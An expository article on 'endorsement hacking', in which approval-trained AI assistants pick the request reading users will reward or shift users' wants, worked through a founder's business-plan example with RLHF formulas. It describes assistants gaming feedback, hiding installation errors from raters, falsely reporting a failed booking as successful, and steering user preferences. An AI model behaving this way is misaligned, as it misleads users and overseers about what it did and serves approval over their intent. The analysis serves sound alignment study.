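# Endorsement hacking: when AI systems choose the reading users will approve over the one they meant

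## What endorsement hacking is and how it differs from sycophancy

Endorsement hacking is a failure of AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The assistant wins a person's approval either by carrying out a task they did not mean or by changing what they want so that they approve of what it did. Developers train these assistants partly on people's judgements of their answers, and ordinary instructions often have more than one meaning. When one meaning would earn more approval than another, training favours that meaning, whether or not the person intended it.

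Suppose a founder who is about to raise money writes to an assistant: "Get my business plan ready for investors on Monday." She wants it to find the weaknesses investors will find, while she still has a weekend to fix them. The assistant instead polishes the prose, tightening the summary and taking the jargon out of the market section. On Friday evening she sees that the plan reads much better and gives the response a thumbs-up. On Monday an investor asks why the sales forecast assumes that no customer ever leaves, and she can't answer.

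The assistant told her nothing false. Her sentence had at least two *readings*, or tasks it could reasonably express. The *intended reading* was the search for weaknesses, and the *approved reading*, the one whose answer she would score highest if asked on Friday, was the polish. Her thumbs-up is an *approval signal*, meaning any judgement that developers use for training. After the investor's question, she would judge the work differently. A judgement made after seeing what the answer led to is a *hindsight judgement*. The training data may still include her thumbs-up from Friday.

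### Two forms

So far, the founder's case is an example of the first form, in which the assistant chooses the reading she will approve. The assistant does something other than what she wants, without changing what she wants.

In the second form, the assistant shifts what the user wants toward the work it has already done. Suppose she writes back that she had hoped for something more critical, and the assistant tells her that investors mainly judge the story. She finds this plausible, and by Sunday she sincerely says that she wanted polish.

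*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a case with the same structure. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging good habits. She ends up eating badly without guilt and endorses the assistant's influence, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

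This second form is harder to pin down than the first, since good advice also changes what people want. A friend who has sat through a hundred pitches might tell the founder that the story matters most, and might be right. The difference is whether the founder's approval is a *reflective endorsement*, meaning one she would still give after learning what is relevant and thinking it over. If she would still be content with the polish after learning that the assistant had no evidence for its remark about investors, then it persuaded her of something she can stand by. Otherwise, it got her approval only by changing what she wanted. Some founders had no settled idea of what "ready" meant when they typed it. The first form hardly applies to them, since there was no intended reading to miss, so the only question is whether they would approve on reflection.

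"Endorsement hacking" is not an established research term, and the literature describes the behaviour under several other names. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses "feedback gaming" for a wider class of behaviour, in which a system gets good feedback by means the feedback was not meant to reward, such as lying. In one of the paper's simulated settings, an assistant's booking tool fails, and the trained assistant sometimes reports a successful booking and sometimes suggests that the trip may be a bad idea. The report is a false answer, while the suggestion is closer to changing what the user wants, because a user who no longer wishes to travel has no reason to complain about the failed booking. Carroll and colleagues write about influence on preferences, which corresponds to this second form. *Why human-AI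 relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) uses "social reward hacking" for using social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that bring short-term rewards, including positive ratings. However, it judges harm by the user's long-term well-being, and the founder's complaint is more narrowly about what she asked for.

The work closest to the first form is on ambiguous questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) observe that assistants tend to assume one interpretation of an ambiguous request, as when a question mentions "football" and the assistant settles on one sport without asking. They call such answers "presumptuous", and speculate that people who judge only the next reply prefer a complete presumptuous answer to a clarifying question. If they are right, approval pushes assistants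 towards guessing, but that would not show that approval decides which guess they make.

### How approval becomes training

The account above depends on a thumbs-up affecting how the model is trained. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training process for ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that has already learned to produce text and train it on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

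Some of those ratings come from people, but people are too slow to score every response a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human judgements. The usual raw material is comparisons. A *rater*, who is a paid person or sometimes another model, reads an instruction that somebody else wrote, looks at two answers and picks the better one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the standard way of turning such choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model:

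$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y$ and $y'$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Suppose raters who see the founder's sentence prefer a polished plan to a list of weaknesses 73% of the time. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, a reward model that fits these choices scores the polished plan about one point higher. The formula has no term for what the founder meant.

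In the last step developers train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure goes by the name of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Its usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the assistant before this stage, and KL measures how far the first has drifted from the second. The drift term keeps the assistant from abandoning everything it learned earlier. The number $\beta$ sets the *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly training pushes the assistant towards high scores.

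If the assistant has only two possible answers and used to polish half the time and list weaknesses the other half, the one-point gap moves it to polishing 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$. So raters who prefer polishing by a little under three to one can produce an assistant that lists weaknesses only 5% of the time. Developers can get a similar effect without further training by drawing several answers and returning only the one with the highest score.

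A thumbs-up comes directly from the user, without a rater. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on an answer. The team then used the model's scores in training, alongside those of separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the team over-represented those messages in the training data. The team wanted to use this feedback because raters work from written guidelines and may not share users' priorities. OpenAI also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days.

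Raters have only the founder's sentence to go on, and may approve the wrong reading because they don't know what she meant. The founder does know, so her feedback should help, but she may still approve the wrong reading out of haste. She presses the button on Friday, with a handsome document in front of her and no investor in the room. She is judging whether she likes the document, and nothing in the interface prompts her to check it against what she had in mind.

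### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the best-known way for an assistant to earn undeserved approval, but the usual definitions do not fit the founder's case. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define it as favouring responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Shapira and colleagues, who prove that training amplifies sycophancy when agreement and reward are correlated among the starting model's answers, count only the endorsement of a false stance that the prompt conveys. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a stricter definition for one of its two behaviours, in which the model repeats a user's claim even though the correct answer differs from it.

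All of these require a claim by the user and a truth to compare it with. The founder would have been a victim of sycophancy if she had asked "Is my sales forecast sound?" in a hopeful tone and the assistant had understood the question but said yes to please her. In the actual case, she made no claim about her forecast for the assistant to agree with, and the assistant could accurately describe every edit it made. The change happened earlier, when the assistant interpreted what she was asking.

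The two failures can occur separately or together, as the founder's case shows when the assistant's reading and its honesty vary independently:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended reading:** find the weaknesses | It points out that the forecast assumes no customer ever leaves. No failure. | It looks for weaknesses, plays down the forecast and praises her grasp of the market. Sycophancy. |
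| **Other reading:** polish the prose | It improves the writing and describes its edits truthfully. Endorsement hacking if approval drew it to this reading, otherwise a misunderstanding. | It improves the writing and assures her that investors will be impressed. Sycophancy, and endorsement hacking too if approval drew it to this reading. |

The case in the lower left cell most needs its own name, because a reader who checks such an answer for truth and flattery will find nothing wrong.

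The approved reading can also be an unpleasant one. A different founder might send the same sentence and only want her typos fixed. If raters are impressed by long, severe critiques, an assistant trained on their approval may give her eleven pages of objections, which would be endorsement hacking without flattery. Even in sycophancy, what people reward is more complicated than flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzes three collections of human preferences. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the widest margins often fell where agreement was appropriate.

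Under broader definitions of sycophancy, the two can overlap. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, drop the requirement of a factual error and propose three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or an assumption; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, which includes scrutiny of premises and coverage of relevant alternatives. They have tried the scheme on only 48 items, but it is clear enough to apply. If the founder's message implied that her plan was basically sound and needed only finishing touches, an assistant that went along with this and kept quiet about the forecast would meet all three conditions. If she implied no such thing and the assistant supplied the assumption itself, the first condition fails and the case is not sycophancy.

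*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) widens the concept in another direction, to include excessive protection of a user's "face", the positive self-image that a person tries to keep up in conversation. One behaviour it measures is accepting the user's framing. In its example, a longboarder who has had some bad falls and nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless, and the assistant gives him tips without suggesting that the fear might be useful. Across eight models, assistants accepted the framing of such questions in 90% of responses on average, compared with 60% for human advisers. Polishing the founder's plan looks similar, and a judge using this measure might well flag it. But the longboarder got an answer to the question he meant and missed a challenge he had not requested, whereas the founder had asked the assistant to challenge the plan.

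Under the broadest definitions, endorsement hacking is one kind of sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the withdrawn OpenAI update, for example, describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, including answers that exploit quirks in the people who evaluate them. A narrower definition of sycophancy is still useful because some tests and remedies for it miss endorsement hacking. A test that plants a false claim in the prompt and counts how often the model repeats it cannot be applied to the founder's message, which contains no such claim. Williams and colleagues found that models which had learned to manipulate simulated users often scored no worse on sycophancy tests than before. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that reduces the reward for agreeing with the user's stance, but it has no effect when the user has not taken one.

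### Misunderstanding

The remaining rival explanation is that the assistant misunderstood her. Ambiguity is common enough to make this plausible. Zhang and colleagues use a set of real Google search questions, and annotators identified about 56% of them as ambiguous. The questions in that set are short and factual, far less open to interpretation than a request to get a document ready.

A single wrong reading isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct, but a pattern of them can help. Suppose 200 founders send the same sentence, and 100 want weaknesses found while 100 want polish. An assistant that cannot tell them apart and picks at random will fail about 50 founders in each group. A second assistant polishes nine times in ten, so it fails 90 of the founders who wanted weaknesses found and 10 of those who wanted polish. Both assistants make about 100 mistakes, but most of the second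 assistant's come from choosing polish. If polish is also the reading that wins more approval, misunderstanding alone no longer explains those mistakes.

The founders in this example are evenly split because the definition requires equal evidence for both readings, including how often people who write such a sentence mean each thing. If 180 of the 200 founders wanted polish, an assistant that always polished would be making the best available guess, even though it would misread the other 20. The lean must also come from approval, which means the assistant would have leaned the other way if raters had rewarded the list of weaknesses. An assistant may instead drift towards polishing because it is better at editing prose than at taking apart a forecast, and that would not count as endorsement hacking.

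Work on sycophancy faces a similar problem, since a model may repeat a user's false claim because it lacks the correct answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* addresses this by studying only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral. The clearest cases of endorsement hacking would pass a similar check. When asked without any pressure to please, the assistant would say that the founder most likely wants the weaknesses in her plan found, but it would polish the plan for her anyway.

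Even a case like that need not involve an intention to deceive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that "sycophant" historically meant someone who was calculatedly insincere for personal gain, which assumes a human agent. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) goes further and denies that language models have interests or social goals. That claim is contested, and the definition of endorsement hacking does not depend on it. An assistant "chooses" the approved reading in the sense that training has made that reading's answers more probable than the evidence about intent would justify. In the founder's case, plans with smoother prose scored better during training than lists of faults, so she could end up with the wrong one without any person or machine intending to mislead her.

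## Formal results: why approval data cannot separate the two readings

Collecting more approvals would not solve the founder's problem. It would reduce the random errors that a reward model makes when it is fitted to only a few hundred comparisons. But her thumbs-up on Friday reflected a liking for good-looking documents that many other people share, and a larger sample of their judgements would only measure that liking more precisely.

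### The equal-score argument

Suppose two assistants have the same abilities. A *meaning-tracker* works out what the user meant and does it. An *approval-tracker* gives whichever answer it predicts will score highest. Developers score both on 1,000 instructions. For 950 of them, the intended reading is also the approved one, so both assistants give the same answers and score, say, 1.0 per instruction. In the other 50, as in the founder's sentence, the two readings differ. On these the approval-tracker still scores 1.0, while the meaning-tracker scores 0.6 because people like its answers less.

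The approval-tracker finishes with 1,000 points and the meaning-tracker with 980. On 10,000 instructions of the same mixture, they finish with 10,000 and 9,800. Dropping the awkward instructions doesn't help, because the two assistants then tie, and more easy instructions only prolong the tie. In general, the approval-tracker's lead per instruction is

$$\bar S_{\text{approval}} - \bar S_{\text{meaning}} = q\,\Delta$$

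where $q$ is the share of instructions on which the readings part and $\Delta$ is the average extra approval on those instructions. $\Delta$ cannot be negative, since the approved reading is by definition the one that scores highest. More data of the same kind therefore cannot put the meaning-tracker ahead.

Approvals are still evidence of what users meant, because people usually approve of what they asked for. An assistant can therefore learn a great deal about intentions from the 950 ordinary cases, but it can't learn from approval that it should give the less popular answer in the other 50.

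The argument also requires that the score come from approval alone. If part of it came from a check on the intended task, such as a test that a program runs correctly, the meaning-tracker could score higher. The approval-tracker must also predict approval well, because one that predicts it poorly would lose points on the ordinary instructions. For a weak assistant, trying to understand the user may well be the best way to please her. Finally, the argument only ranks the two assistants by score. Training starts from an existing model and may stop before it reaches the top scorer, so a model that already tracks meaning might keep doing so, especially where the scores tie.

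To separate the two readings, developers need information that depends on what the founder meant rather than how much she likes the result. She could write down that she wants the forecast attacked before she sees any answer, or the assistant could ask her. She could also rate the answer on Tuesday, after the investor's question, but that rating would depend partly on luck, because a lenient investor might never have asked. Developers could also have people record the purpose of each instruction they write, then score the answers against that purpose. A few hundred of these records might correct a fault that a million approval ratings given on Friday would not.

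### How far training moves the assistant

A lead of 20 points in 1,000 sounds too small to matter. A theorem by Shapira and colleagues makes it possible to calculate the effect on the founder's own sentence. For any behaviour, the change that RLHF produces is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_\beta}$$

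Here $g$ is 1 when an answer shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not, so its average is how often the behaviour occurs. The left-hand side is the change in that frequency from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to the trained assistant $\pi_\beta$. As before, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. Training multiplies each answer's probability by the weight $e^{\beta r}$, then divides by $Z_\beta$, the average weight under the starting model, so that the new probabilities add up to one. The covariance is positive when answers that show the behaviour have larger weights on average than answers that don't.

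Shapira and colleagues use this result to study agreement with a user's false beliefs and do not discuss readings. But the theorem holds for any bounded $g$, so $g$ can also mark answers that follow the approved reading.

Suppose the starting model polishes the founder's plan 20% of the time and looks for weaknesses the other 80%. Polished plans get a reward of 1.0 and lists of weaknesses get 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap of 0.4 means that raters mildly prefer polish, choosing it about 60% of the time. At a pressure of 5, the weights are $e^{5} \approx 148$ for polish and $e^{3} \approx 20$ for weaknesses, and the average weight is $0.2 \times 148 + 0.8 \times 20 \approx 46$. For a yes-or-no behaviour with a single reward for each option, the covariance is the product of the two starting shares and the difference in weights, $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (148 - 20) \approx 20.5$.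 Dividing by 46 gives an increase of about 45 percentage points, so the trained assistant polishes about 65% of the time.

The same calculation gives the assistant's share of polished plans at other pressures and rewards:

| Optimisation pressure | Polish scores 0.4 higher | Equal scores | Weaknesses score 0.4 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 20% | 14% |
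| 5 | 65% | 20% | 3% |
| 10 | 93% | 20% | 0.5% |

At a pressure of 10, a 60% preference among raters turns an assistant that usually looks for weaknesses into one that almost never does. The formula applies to each instruction separately, so the result is the same even though only 50 instructions in 1,000 are like this one. This is an idealisation, because a real model uses the same parameters for every instruction and habits from the other 950 carry over. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge that actual training only approximates their optimum.

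When both readings earn the same reward, the covariance is zero, so an assistant that starts out misreading 20% of founders will keep misreading 20% of them, however strong the pressure. This would be a misunderstanding rather than endorsement hacking, but approval training need not remove it either.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the shift nearly vanishes when the starting model is confident. If the starting model polishes only 1% of the time, the gap of 0.4 raises that share to 7% at a pressure of 5 and 36% at a pressure of 10, so confidence limits the shift only while the pressure is moderate.

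The two-answer example leaves out that each reading allows many answers of varying quality. Suppose every polished plan earns 1, while 95% of the lists of weaknesses earn 0 and the other 5% are brilliant and earn 3. Polish has a much higher average, and at a pressure of 1 training favours it. At a pressure of 3, the brilliant lists have such large weights that training favours the search for weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues give a general example of this reversal. The opposite can also happen, when a few irresistible documents lead training to favour a reading that people like less on average.

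### From raters' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap of 0.4 to what they call mixed pairs, each made up of one answer that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. For each pair they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If the reward model's formula can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the difference between the mean rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. They also prove that, when the fit is imperfect, the average still has the same sign as this difference, provided the average is large compared with the error.

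In a mixed pair, the two responses follow different readings of the request, such as a polished plan and a list of weaknesses. When raters compare two polished plans, the reward model learns how to polish a plan well, but not whether to polish it at all. A developer could therefore have a very large set of comparisons, hardly any of which bear on the choice of reading.

Even in mixed pairs, winning most comparisons is not enough to create the gap. Suppose nine polished plans in ten beat the list of weaknesses 60% of the time, and the tenth is so garbled that it loses 99% of the time. Polished plans win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is slightly lower than the list's because the heavy losses outweigh the mild wins. To predict which reading training will favor, developers need to know how strong the preferences are as well as how often each reading wins.

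Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user offers a belief, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then drew several answers per prompt from another model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement rose on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the rest.

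This supports the claim that the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of change. But the experiment shows false answers being favored, not wrong readings, because the question stayed the same throughout. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The researchers obtained the agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, and they note that the reward models may have rewarded the encouraging style as well as the agreement.

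Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that users' ratings of answers to their own questions produce more sycophancy than strangers' ratings, because users hold the misconceptions behind their questions. But users may well be the better raters of whether a system understood their request, since a stranger rating in the founder's place could not have noticed the wrong reading.

### Why a penalty needs labels of intent

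The correction that Shapira and colleagues derive for sycophancy is a penalty on the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs while changing the trained assistant as little as possible:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m^1}{m^0}\right\}$$

where $m^1$ is the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing answers and $m^0$ the average among correcting ones. Putting polish and weaknesses in their place, the founder's example gives $\frac{1}{5}\log(148/20) \approx 0.4$, exactly the advantage that polish enjoyed. After the penalty both readings earn 0.6 and the assistant goes back to polishing 20% of the time. The correction blocks the increase and leaves the original 20% alone.

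Computing the penalty for sycophancy requires both a detector that compares the answer with the user's stated belief and a way to tell whether that belief is false. Both are difficult. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training against a noisy detector may lead the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Still, most of the information needed for detection is available in the conversation and the facts.

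The detector may find nothing when the system chooses the wrong reading. Suppose two founders send the same sentence and receive the same polished plan, but only one of them wanted weaknesses found. The penalty should apply only to her plan, yet the two texts are identical. The detector would need a label for each founder's intended reading, and her approval can't serve as that label because she gave a thumbs-up to the wrong reading.

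A different proposal is to change the question raters answer. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without experiments, argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy and that developers should ask what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. This could help with false statements, which people can check one by one. But a rater who didn't know that the founder had asked for something else would find nothing wrong with the polished plan.

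### Inferring wants from imperfect choices

A thumbs-up is a choice. To infer what a person wanted from many such choices, a method would have to allow for her haste and bias, which nobody can observe separately. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into two hidden parts. A reward function $R$ represents what she values. A planner $p$ turns those values into actions, and includes all her skill, haste and prejudice. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

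Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is almost trivial, since one can choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person values. The founder's thumbs-up is consistent with her wanting polish and judging well, and equally consistent with her wanting the weaknesses found but judging by appearances. Watching her rate another thousand documents would not settle which is true, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

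Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both what a person wants and how she acts on it, and they find that this measure picks out absurd explanations. One of the simplest is that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants exactly whatever she does, and so never makes a mistake. Reversing both her wants and the way she acts on them also adds little to the program's length, and someone who perfectly pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets every decision backwards.

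These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language, a condition the paper cannot make fully precise. The further claim that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones is a conjecture, but a plausible one, because a realistic account would have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates.

On the explanation that she never makes a mistake, whatever she approves is what she wanted. A developer who takes approval at face value assumes something close to this. Under that assumption, the first form of endorsement hacking is impossible, and no approval data could show that the assumption is wrong.

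Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate what would help. Alice holds a very strong hand and matches Bob's bet, though he has been playing with great confidence. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. These opposite goals lead to the same move. Someone who could see whether she reached her decision by counting cards or by reading Bob would know which goal she had. Similarly, learning whether the founder checked the forecast before pressing the button would reveal more than the press itself.

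Intentions are still knowable. People often agree when they guess what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a sensible choice. The theorem applies to an observer who makes no such assumptions. Even the modest assumption that people can usually say what they meant makes the founder's statement of purpose better evidence than her reaction to a handsome document. But developers have to supply that assumption themselves, because the approvals can't confirm it.

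### Raters who see only part of the picture

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers raters who reason well but see only part of what the system did. Each rater forms a belief about what happened and, with some random noise, prefers the behaviour that seems better given that belief. The paper proves that ordinary RLHF then trains the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

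Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. The assistant can run a command that hides error messages. If an installation fails with its errors hidden, the log is blank, and the rater must guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. A rater who seldom suspects hiding will prefer the blank log to one with a visible error, so training rewards hiding errors. They call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the system gains approval while making raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best system.

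A suspicious rater creates the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation prints nothing by default. A rater who takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job will reward it for printing a long log that the rater would rather not read. This is *overjustification*, in which the system corrects an underestimate but leaves the person worse off. Suppose events fully determine what raters see, the system that looks best to them is not truly best, and the truly best system doesn't look best. Then the system that looks best must show at least one of these two faults when compared with the truly best one.

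In these examples the assistant creates a false impression of its own conduct. The founder's rater can see the whole document but not what she intended. The mathematics could apply to her case if we treated her intention as a hidden fact about the situation, though Lang and colleagues do not apply it that way. Suppose she had told the assistant on Thursday that investors would tear the plan apart and that she needed to know where. If the rater sees only Friday's sentence and guesses that most people who write it want polish, the assistant earns more approval by ignoring its evidence that she wants criticism.

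Lang and colleagues show that developers can fail to correct for what raters cannot see, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the raters' beliefs. Suppose that after a successful installation, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant did or didn't suppress error messages. The average is 4 whether the rater values the two cases at 4 and 4 or at 8 and 0. Both pairs lead to the same comparisons, so no learning method can tell which pair the rater holds. The researchers call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*, which is sometimes zero, as in the example with the long log.

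The researchers also tried the correction in four small simulations. Ordinary training failed to find the best behaviour in all four, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

### Whether careful, informed raters close the gap

A defender of approval training could reply that these failures all involve hasty or ignorant people and that developers should find better ones, and the formal results partly support this. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if raters see everything relevant and choose by their true values with only random noise, their comparisons contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. In the founder's example, a rater who reliably favoured the intended reading would reverse the gap, and polishing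 would fall from 20% to 3% at a pressure of 5.

A minority of careful raters would be enough. Suppose hasty raters prefer polish 60% of the time and careful ones, who know what the founder wanted, prefer it only 10% of the time. If a fifth of the raters are careful, raters overall choose the two readings equally often. If more than a fifth are careful, training pushes the assistant towards finding weaknesses.

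However, this calculation assumes that the careful raters know what she wanted, which they could not have learned just by being careful. Developers could tell them, but only by first collecting the missing label, and the label, rather than the raters' care, would then separate the two readings.

Founders who rate their own answers know what they meant, but different founders mean different things by the same sentence. Suppose 60% want polish and 40% want weaknesses found, and each carefully approves only what she meant. A reward model given only the sentence and the answers learns a 60% preference for polish, which is again a gap of 0.4. At a pressure of 10, the assistant polishes for 93% of founders, including nearly all of those who wanted weaknesses found. This isn't endorsement hacking, since polish is the better guess for any one founder. But even though every founder rated correctly,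 the approvals didn't show which kind of founder the assistant was serving.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, note that someone who sees a system's entire output may still lack the competence to assess it, as with a difficult mathematical proof. They add that people may not have full access to their own values when they try to assign a number to an outcome. A founder who can't spot a bad sales forecast can't tell whether the assistant searched for weaknesses properly, however carefully she reads. Another problem is that some raters' choices change with the wording of a question.

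Lang and Forré propose modelling what the person believed she was judging. In an early experiment they describe, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and approved because it seemed to be grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers knew about the mistaken belief, they could credit the approval to grasping and train the robot to grasp. Similarly, if the founder pressed the button because she believed the assistant had checked her forecast, her approval should count in favour of checking forecasts.

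The proposal is theoretical, and Lang and Forré do not expect anyone to model human beliefs exactly. They prove that a looser model can be enough under certain conditions, and suggest building one from existing AI models. But even an exact model of the founder's beliefs would not help if she knew on Friday that she had received only polish and liked it anyway.

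## Formal results: when the system can change what the user wants

The arguments so far are about whether the founder's approval reveals what she wants, and they rely on her wants staying fixed. But by Sunday, the assistant's remark that investors mainly judge the story has changed what she wants. The assistant did well by the view she holds on Sunday, but not by the one she held on Friday. The theorems about approval data can't settle which view should count, because they assume she has only one set of wants.

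### A user whose judgement can move

Carroll and colleagues build the change into the model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system takes an action $a$ in a state $s$ and earns a reward from a function that never changes. They add a variable $\theta$ for the user's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges. Each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and an action can alter the world, the user or both:

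$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

For the founder, $s$ is the document and $\theta$ is her idea of what makes it ready. The remark about investors changes $\theta$ but not the document, so she scores the same polished plan higher on Sunday than on Friday. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no course of action is best by the standards of every state the user could reach. In that case, "best for her" has no definite meaning until someone decides which state's standards to use.

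Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy content or leave him alone. In his natural state he hates the stuff and scores it at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his natural state. Recommender systems that learn from clicks score each step by the user as he is at that step. Counting "leave him alone" as zero, $H$ steps of conspiracy content add up to

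$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

One step loses 100 points, two break even, three gain 100 and ten gain 800. So over any horizon longer than two steps, a system that maximises this total turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one, even though his feedback is honest at every step.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple deterministic settings in which the system can change what the user wants once, permanently. If the average score per step after the change beats the best average available without it, then influence is optimal over a long enough horizon, however much it lowers the score at first. In the founder's conversation, suppose the remark irritates her and lowers her score by 2 points, but she then gives every later message half a point more than she otherwise would. From the fifth later message onwards, the total score is higher than it would have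 been without the remark. A system trained on scores for whole conversations would learn to seek this gain, but one trained on scores for single replies would not.

Training only on single replies, a horizon of one step, leaves the natural Bob alone, but it can still reward influence that works immediately. A misleading headline gets its click at once, while the reader's disillusionment comes later, beyond a short horizon. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The assistant could also put its remark about investors in the same reply as the polished plan and benefit within that reply.

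Bob's numbers don't show that the influence was bad, either. The same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and most people would thank her teacher for persisting. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story in an example but keeping the mathematics the same. We object to what happens to Bob because of what we know about conspiracy theories, and the model doesn't include that knowledge.

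### Scoring everything by the first self

Developers could record what the user wants at the start and use that standard throughout. This works if Bob starts in his natural state, because every exposure then counts as −100 forever. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when developers record his preferences, every exposure counts as +100. If Bob later drifts back to his natural state by chance, the best policy by the recorded standard is to convert him again, even though he would now rather be left alone. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Recording his preferences again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to stay one.

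They describe a more ordinary version with Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when developers learn his preferences, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, including ones he would have come to question. Similarly, an AI system may keep encouraging a first-time founder's initial belief that investors read only the summary.

Judging the assistant by the user's original preferences is supposed to remove any reason to influence the user, but it can require influence instead. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life wouldn't make him happy. Judged by that ambition, the assistant should motivate him to write. He becomes a poet and dislikes it, at −10 points a step by his new standard, but the assistant should still keep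 him at it to serve an ambition he no longer has.

### Alice's endorsement

Alice ends up content with the unhealthy habits she had asked her assistant to prevent. Her contentment does not prove that no harm was done, even though she is the one who has to live with them.

Her contentment is weak evidence that the change was good for her, though. Suppose the assistant's soothing leaves 95 people in 100 content, whether their health worries were groundless or well founded. Then Alice's contentment doesn't help us tell which kind of worry she had. Her endorsement would support the change only if she would have been less likely to give it had the change been bad for her, and training a system on later satisfaction rewards methods that win endorsement in both cases.

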